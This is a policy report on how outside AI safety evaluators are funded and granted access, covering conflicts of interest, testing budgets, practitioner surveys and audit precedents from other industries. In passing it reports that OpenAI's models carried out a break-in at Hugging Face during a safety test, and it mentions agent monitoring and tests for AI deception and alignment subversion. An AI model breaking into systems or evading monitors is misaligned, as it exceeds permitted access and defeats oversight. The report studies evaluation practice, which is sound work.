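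Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training for another reason. He argues that a capable model with bad aims can already cause harm during training or internal tests, so the public launch is no longer the most important barrier. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because OpenAI's models carried it out during a safety test. If Hobbhahn is right, the number of days testers get before launch is becoming a less useful measure of safety, and outside testers need access for months at a time.

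The companies also answer that they keep monitoring a model after release. Monitoring can catch misuse that no tester imagined, but usually after someone has tried it. That makes it a poor safeguard against a single irreversible act, though a good one against scams that start small. The public can't judge how well monitoring works from the number of blocked actions alone, because a low figure could mean that AI agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. For example, Anthropic's system for its own agents blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions in August 2026, according to IT之家.

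Anthropic has offered to let outsiders check claims like these. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and monitor key measurements, including how the company divides its computing. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to do this even if its rivals don't.

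The public may still see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. A similar arrangement would suit evaluation budgets, which are probably less sensitive than research methods. An embedded evaluator could confirm, for example, that a test took 40 people three weeks without publishing how the test works.

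### What counts as safety spending

Outsiders generally can't find out how much a frontier developer spent on evaluating a particular model, how many hours its staff spent on the tests, or how much of the planned testing it dropped to meet a launch date. They also can't find out how much computing OpenAI has supplied under its 2023 pledge. A company could work out all of these figures from its own records if it decided what to count.

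Deciding what counts as safety spending is difficult. US accounting rules require companies to disclose research and development spending, but don't define a category for AI safety. Much of the work also has a commercial purpose. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A test of whether a model can find software flaws measures a danger, but the score also helps sell the model to programmers. Delays are hard to count too, because sales lost during a two-week pause never appear in the accounts as a cost.

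The US Census Bureau had a similar problem when it began surveying factories about their spending on pollution control in the 1970s. Spending on a chimney filter is easy to classify, but a new furnace may burn more cleanly and also save fuel, so someone has to decide how much of its price counts as pollution control.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log each job on its chips, with the hours used and the type of work. To verify a slowdown in AI development, the logs would separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. "Everything else" includes serving customers, so the method would need another category to measure safety work. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That error might be tolerable for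 a category that makes up more than half of a company's computing, but it would be far too large for one like Anthropic's safety work, which was only about 6% of a smaller total.

The definition of safety can affect a developer's reported safety share more than any measurement error. For example, a developer might spend $1 billion a year on research and development, including $10 million on testing for dangerous abilities, $50 million on alignment research, $60 million on training its models to refuse harmful requests, and $80 million on monitoring and security. It could report that safety takes 1%, 6%, 12% or 20% of its budget, depending on how many of these it includes. If it also counted $150 million of work on making its models' answers more accurate, the share would reach 35%, enough to meet the one-third that some researchers have proposed, without any additional testing.

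## Who funds the outside evaluators

Developers run most of the safety evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card.

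The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Much of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

A made-up example shows how to compare a funding network with chance. Suppose 10 evaluators each draw two funders at random from a pool of 20. Each funder then has a one in ten chance of backing any given evaluator, and the chance that at least one funder backs six or more evaluators is about 0.3%. If one funder backed that many in a real network of this size, luck would be a poor explanation. But that wouldn't show the funder was trying to control anyone. Few donors care about testing frontier AI, so evaluators that need grants tend to apply to the same ones.

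The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely explain how developers choose and pay evaluators. A count of evaluations also doesn't measure effort, since an automated test that takes an afternoon counts as much as an eight-week laboratory trial.

An outside evaluator has a conflict of interest if something gives it a reason to favour one answer, such as a fee, a need for access, shares, a friendship or the hope of a job. Its finding is biased if it would have reached a different one without the conflict. Critics often treat a conflict as if it were a biased finding. There is plenty of public evidence of conflicts, but hardly any on whether they have changed a finding.

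### Evaluators that take developers' money

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they can receive cash, API credits or both, and some decline payment. No payment depends on the results.

That rule prevents bonuses for clean reports, but an evaluator may still worry about losing the next contract. Suppose it earns $400,000 per release and expects to test four releases. If a harsh report on the first one ends the relationship, the evaluator keeps the first $400,000 but loses $1.2 million in future fees.

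OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. Evaluators may publish non-commercial research based on their work, but only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it approved. The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator that signed these terms would need permission to reveal its fee, which may be one reason outsiders know so little about who pays whom.

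In September 2026 OpenAI added a set of principles for assessors. One is that the company should get time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually give software companies time for fixes too, because early publication helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding concerns the company's own conduct.

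Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market value, at least until the field develops a better arrangement. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and work that would misrepresent its results. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

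The rule against grants can make sense even for an organisation that accepts fees. A fee pays for a defined piece of work, and outsiders could in principle compare it with what others charge. A grant has no market price, so nobody can tell whether a company gave generously because it liked the last report.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, caps its income from for-profit developers at 10% of its annual revenue, under the consulting policy in its *We are committed to transparency*. It charges them market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them. If FAR.AI raised $9 million elsewhere, it could take up to $1 million from developers. If its other income then halved to $4.5 million, the limit would also halve, to $500,000. The cap protects FAR.AI's independence, but it also prevents FAR.AI from replacing lost donations with developers' fees.

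FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It does sign non-disclosure agreements, which often prevent it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, but it won't sign anything that limits what it can say about public models.

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also works for the companies it studies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and later to audit the benchmark's data. It also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence.

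Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark measures ability, not safety, but OpenAI's funding of it led to what is probably the best-known dispute over a developer's money in AI evaluation. Epoch AI didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, the month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. This was a serious failure to disclose a conflict of interest. But when Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of only about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false, but it does show that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder.

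Larger firms are entering the business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture on a full-service evaluation practice, and warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the practice's independence. An Illinois law will add to demand. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that, from January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

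### Evaluators that refuse it

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI.

METR used to be less strict about money from AI companies' employees. In an undated fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was open to donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. With a budget of $10 million, it could have taken almost $5 million from people who might own shares in the companies it assessed. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". That wording should also stop employees from giving through someone else's fund, but it doesn't mention former employees, who may still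 own shares.

METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could pay the public price to test a released model. It couldn't buy access to an unreleased one, so the company's permission matters more to METR than the free tokens.

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Mint Research. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that AVERI had also received donations from current and former employees below executive level. METR would now refuse donations from current employees.

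One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check companies against. It stands to gain if audits become common, which AVERI campaigns for. A policy that covers only money from developers would miss this conflict of interest.

In August 2026, AVERI published an account of its test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The test used secure hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation, but AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report. The published account described the method and included no safety score.

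| Evaluator | Cash from developers | Other rules and support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Uses free tokens; refuses gifts from developers' employees |
| AVERI | Refuses, including from executives | Accepts API credits; has taken gifts from non-executive employees |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market rates | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates |
| FAR.AI | Charges market rates where practical | Caps developers' share at 10% of revenue |
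| Epoch AI | Charges at least what consultants do | Invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks |

When an evaluator refuses a fee, somebody else has to pay its staff. AVERI's launch budget gives a rough idea of the cost. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years. The full $13 million works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

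METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At AVERI's rate, METR's donors spent about $245,000 on a study of a company that could easily have afforded it. A few hundred people do outside safety evaluation full-time. If there are 300, they would cost about $139 million a year at the same rate. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, but it is a lot for a few donors to pay.

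### Where the donors' money comes from

Epoch AI lists the gifts of $70,000 or more it has received since June 2022, with amounts for nearly all of them. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million total, or about 96%. Almost half of that came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The percentage excludes smaller gifts and Epoch AI's commercial income, but no developer comes close to having that much influence over its budget.

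Grants can also be irregular. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety methods, reported about $10 million in revenue for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue may look worse than it was, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. Still, at the 2024 rate of spending, $6.5 million would last a little over two years.

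Some of the donors have also invested in AI companies. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first funding round. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to the overall pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. It asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

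The usual reply, which Bak-Coleman anticipates, is that some of these investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and can't profit personally. That answers the suspicion that they are protecting their own fortunes, but the financial link remains because a charity whose wealth is in AI shares has more to give away when the shares rise. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but that rule doesn't cover the wealth behind the grants.

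Stock market listings could make the link much stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the owners will find it easier to turn those pledges into grants, and AI safety is an obvious cause for them to support. METR's rule would bar direct gifts from current employees. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, and METR lists such funds among its supporters.

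When a foundation that owns shares in an AI developer also funds an evaluator, the share price matters much less to the evaluator's budget than whether the foundation tolerates bad news about its own investment. As a rough example, suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of one developer's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, including $5 million to an evaluator. If a critical report knocked 2% off the share price and the foundation cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose $100,000 a year. If the foundation ended the grant because it disliked the report, the evaluator would lose the full $5 million a year.

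### Public money and the industry's own fund

Governments can fund evaluations without money from developers or philanthropists. The UK gave the taskforce that became AISI an initial £100 million in 2023. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI is more than twice that amount.

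Some public money goes to private evaluators. Besides the support from AISI, METR receives a small part of its income from a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Epoch AI has done consulting work for the AI Office and the British government. A contract with a regulator gives an evaluator an incentive to find problems, since finding none may weaken its case for the next contract.

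Public institutes also face the problem of access, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. AISI is part of a ministry that also promotes the British technology industry, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services have supported AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research. In the United States, the White House favours letting the industry police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). An institute that depends on annual appropriations can't easily ignore that preference.

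The companies have also pooled money for research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, which had more than $10 million for independent research, including better ways to evaluate frontier models. Researchers it funds depend less on any single company. But the companies' own Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund since 2025, so the fund lacks the independent control that advocates of pooled funding want.

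### Access, shares, friends and jobs

*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that companies control the terms of an evaluation whether or not they pay for it. OpenAI's latest programme supports this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access is less than Altman promised.

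The evaluators won some concessions. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers can at least learn to trust the conclusions less. But this permission doesn't give Apollo Research a right to return after the four months end.

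Gyges (2026) focuses on the same weakness in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a response to Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators such as METR. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The criticism is fair, since a bank can't remove its supervisors, but it is an argument for legislation, because a change in funding wouldn't give METR legal powers.

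An evaluator may have a reason to favour an AI company that owns shares in it over that company's competitors. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses this case to criticise AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling them. The public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic still owns its stake or has any say in Goodfire's work. If the investment affected the assessment, it would more likely make Goodfire too hard on OpenAI than too soft.

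Personal ties are common in such a small field. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had finished, which leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the seat while it was under way.

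People in the field also reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of the companies are well suited to judge their models. Someone who has trained a frontier model will notice things that a newcomer misses, and a strict ban on past ties would exclude many of the best evaluators. Medical journals deal with similar problems mostly by asking for disclosure of ties over a fixed period. Bak-Coleman notes that the period is 48 months at *PNAS*, a scientific journal.

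AEF-1's checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. One member of METR's team on the Anthropic study was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in the report, but could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also found that a METR employee had left OpenAI and then worked on a report assessing OpenAI, which the checklist did not show. The job talks are probably more serious, because someone who hopes to be hired has a direct reason to avoid offending the developer. Evaluators could easily fix both problems by adding recent jobs and current negotiations to the form.

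METR's conflict policy is stricter than the checklist. Staff must write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether an outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The policy is sensible, but METR applies the test to itself. The agreed protocols for embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

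### Whether the conflicts have changed any findings

None of these cases shows that an evaluator softened a conclusion to please a developer, and some evaluators have published conclusions that developers can't have wanted. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

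METR wrote both reviews while it depended on Anthropic for access. Apollo Research, which asks for payment, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. These examples show that dependent evaluators don't always approve. Dependence could still have a subtler effect, such as leading an evaluator to write "plausible" where a more independent team would have written "likely". Anthropic's redactions would make that hard for outsiders to detect in METR's study of Anthropic's research.

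Critics also disagree about the direction of any bias. METR's opponents complain about its ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement whose donors often worry about AI causing a catastrophe. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator more lenient, while a donor who fears extinction might make it more alarmist. These influences may not cancel out, but an evaluator under pressure from both sides is harder to accuse of simply serving the industry.

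Far too few outside evaluations exist to test statistically whether evaluators with a conflict of interest report fewer serious problems. Suppose independent evaluators report a serious problem in 40% of their tests, and evaluators with a conflict in 25%. A researcher would need about 150 evaluations of each kind, or 300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 75 system cards in the ICML study contain only about 166 outside evaluations, and those cover different models and risks.

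To test directly whether payment affects an evaluator's findings, a developer could give the same model snapshot, instructions and number of days to two teams, one that it pays and one that it doesn't. A third party could then compare the reports without knowing which was which. Economists have run experiments on who pays the inspector in other industries, but nobody appears to have tried one on AI evaluators. OpenAI's pilot won't provide this comparison, at least for two of its four assessors, because their tasks differ. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment, while Transluce is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

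## What practitioners say about time and money for testing

Company accounts and funding records don't show how managers decide whether a test gets one week or four, so researchers have tried to find out by asking the people who do the work. Most of these studies cover "responsible AI", a broader field than safety evaluation that includes fairness, privacy and transparency, and few focus on frontier developers. They are still the best public evidence of how organisations set testing budgets.

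### Why a developer runs one test and not another

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, such as biased outputs, privacy and energy use. They also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviewers asked what motivated evaluations, what prevented them, and which barrier was most pressing.

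One interviewee, who works on model design at a for-profit company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They also said that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down given the political climate. Offensive content gets far more attention. A university evaluator explained that companies already see toxic output as a risk to their reputation, and see bias as less of one. These accounts fit the economic argument that developers have less reason to test for harms to people who aren't their customers.

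Some gaps come from a lack of resources. One evaluator said that designing new methods was "incredibly time consuming", and an interviewee at a non-profit cited a lack of research staff. But cost can't easily explain why developers stopped reporting things they used to report. The five models released in the second quarter of 2022 had an average score of 2.0 for reporting on environmental costs, and the 22 released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.27. Another company employee said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. The scores cover only what companies published, so companies may still measure their energy use and keep the figures private.

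Developers' reports averaged 0.77 overall, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers because their reports scored zero on every topic they left out. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so few of them would score zero on it.

### What business leaders plan to spend

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a survey of business leaders in several regions and industries about the main obstacles to responsible AI measures. Stanford HAI ran the survey with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and again in 2025.

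| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of support from executives | 16% | 14% |

Leaders cite a lack of knowledge as an obstacle more often than a lack of money, which fits the earlier finding that skilled evaluators are scarce. Few cite a lack of executive support, but many respondents may be executives themselves.

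The survey also covered how much each organisation expected to invest in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million. Of those with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more. The other 59% expected to invest less than that, which is less than about 0.08% of their annual revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million would exceed that share by spending $420,000. Only part of this money goes to testing, and the survey doesn't show how much.

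Only 16% of the leaders said that responsible AI policies had delayed getting products to market, and 19% said the policies had sped it up. A clear policy can save time if it spares teams from arguing over every approval. But a company would also report no delay if its evaluators had to finish by a fixed launch date.

### Working to the launch date

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Evaluators often have to work within timelines and budgets set by the teams building the product. Some said this left them time for only surface-level bias checks. When employees ask to do more, leadership often resists if the work would cost money or delay a launch.

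Suppose a product team plans a 12-week project and reserves the last ten working days for testing. If development overruns by eight days and the launch date stays the same, the evaluators have two days left. The plan may still show ten days, and nobody decided that two were enough.

Testing can also be left with whatever staff remain, because companies tend to assign engineers to the main model first and senior managers put new posts into product development. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, internal teams tried to bring in outside specialists to help evaluate a model, but failed because the budget was too small and the specialists' schedules didn't match the project's. Start-ups have a harder time than large technology companies because they are under pressure to survive and often have no dedicated team.

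The most detailed account of testing under pressure comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that point can mean expensive design changes. One tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise, the boss was hinting that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. When another tester's team paused the sensors that fed a weather prediction system, the leadership angrily ordered them to stop the attacks.

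Employees in almost any department will say they need more time and staff, so complaints about shortages are fairly weak evidence that testing is underfunded. An order to stop a successful attack is much stronger evidence of a problem with testing, because the testers had already found the flaw and a larger budget wouldn't have made the result more welcome.

Staffing also suggests that testing is a low priority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another testing team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when problems are cheaper to fix. Frontier developers already do some testing during development.

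### Who can ask for more time

In the late 2010s, companies often had nobody whose job was to ask about fairness. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) is based on interviews with 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies and a survey of another 267. According to Deng and colleagues, many participants in this and similar early studies had never tested a system for fairness. Some teams looked for bias only after outsiders complained.

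*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI projects. They most often complained that nobody was accountable, that incentives were misaligned and that companies acted only under outside pressure. Participants at a workshop on the early results recommended giving people at several levels of a company veto power.

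The 25 people interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, described product teams as friendly and willing to help. A bigger problem was that leaders gave ethics workers little authority and few resources, so a concern that might stall a launch could go unaddressed. Companies rewarded measurable results from new products, and a harm that never happened is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade others. Earlier research cited by Ren and colleagues found that employees often did this work as volunteers and that it rarely helped their careers.

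Companies have since made the work more formal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs and set procedures for fairness testing, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documenting evaluations. In the AI Index survey, the share of organisations where no department was mainly responsible for AI governance fell from 9% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. Specialist AI governance staff had main responsibility at 17% of organisations, up from 14%, but it was still most often held by information security, at 21%.

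A named owner can ask for a budget and take the blame if testing is inadequate. But the owner may still lack what the workshop participants wanted, the power to delay a launch. Even OpenAI's advisory group on safeguards can only make recommendations.

### When customers or regulators ask

Practitioners without the authority to order a delay have to persuade someone who has it. Deng and colleagues found that they mostly appeal to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, or regulation. In two of the studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Unlike the company's own testers, Apple could keep the app out of the store.

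However, Deng and colleagues report a warning from several studies that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial compliance or publicity.

Many companies also respond to regulation. In 2025, 60% of the organisations in the AI Index survey said the EU's data protection law influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 43% cited the EU AI Act. Only 12% cited no regulation, down from 17% a year earlier. Practitioners find that the threat of penalties is especially persuasive in companies that already have a legal or compliance department.

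Still, a legal requirement doesn't guarantee a proper budget. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. In China, a specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single out one firm when violations were common.

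These accounts give some support to the worry that companies will test no more than the law requires. But they come from only a few people and mostly concern rules about content, not catastrophic risks. They also don't show that the companies would have tested more without the rule.

### Evaluators at universities

Academics are also short of time, even without a product to launch. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what prevented them from running studies with human participants. They ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by funding and access to participants. These problems can make each other worse, because a project stalls while researchers wait for a funding decision. One researcher had to abandon a planned study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant. Others had advisers who discouraged research on people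 altogether.

The price of computing affects which systems academics test. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent its questions through public chat interfaces. This avoided some of the cost of large-scale testing through the interfaces that companies sell to programmers, but it took extra engineering to keep the data collection running. Testing the chat version also has the advantage that most people use it. Even so, most researchers will probably choose whichever version is easier to test.

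Costs are a greater obstacle in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power. Providers also charge in US dollars, so if an evaluator's grant is in a local currency that loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, it pays for a fifth fewer tests.

More money can sometimes make up for limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing may allow important audits even when a company won't give the auditor more access to its model. Regulators could therefore require companies to supply whichever an audit needs most: access, data or computing.

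Academics may also spend scarce money on tests that companies ignore. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling so that mental health experts could agree on which answers were harmful. But the participants often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published tests.

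Five interviews is a small sample, but the AI Index found something similar in public reports. It looked for results on nine responsible AI benchmarks for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. A benchmark developer could avoid some wasted work by asking companies, before paying the experts, what evidence would change a decision to release a model.

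### Who agrees to answer

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. Direct observation is even harder. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on 22 interviews instead because companies usually keep their red teaming confidential, and academics often do the same until they publish.

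This could bias the findings in either direction. Frustrated employees may be more willing to volunteer, making conditions look worse than they are, but people with the most damaging stories may have the most to lose by telling them. The interview method can also influence the answers. In their guide, Reuel and colleagues instructed interviewers to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged participants to look for reasons why companies were doing badly.

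Business leaders are judging organisations they help run, so they may rate them too favourably. Even so, the share who rated their organisation's response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025.

The AI Index survey is also a poor guide to frontier developers. Only 12% of respondents considered national security a relevant AI risk, and only 7% said the same of physical safety. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers may reasonably ignore both risks, but a company whose model might help someone build a weapon can't. The survey's 48% figure for budget constraints therefore doesn't mean that about half of frontier developers lack money for testing. The survey also left out China, and only nine of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from Asia.

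Researchers could get firmer evidence by comparing the time and staff evaluators requested for a test with what they received. The IEEE Computer Society's code expects engineers to estimate time and staffing, so some companies should have the records.

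## Evidence from other industries on who pays the inspector

Studies of pollution control, bond ratings, company accounts and medicines have examined whether payment changes an evaluator's findings, which interviews can't show. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

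Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to do properly, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Comparing an audit's price with the cost of doing it properly would work for AI too. If a developer bought an audit for $50,000 when the work normally costs $300,000 or more, readers would have good reason to doubt it, whatever its conclusion.

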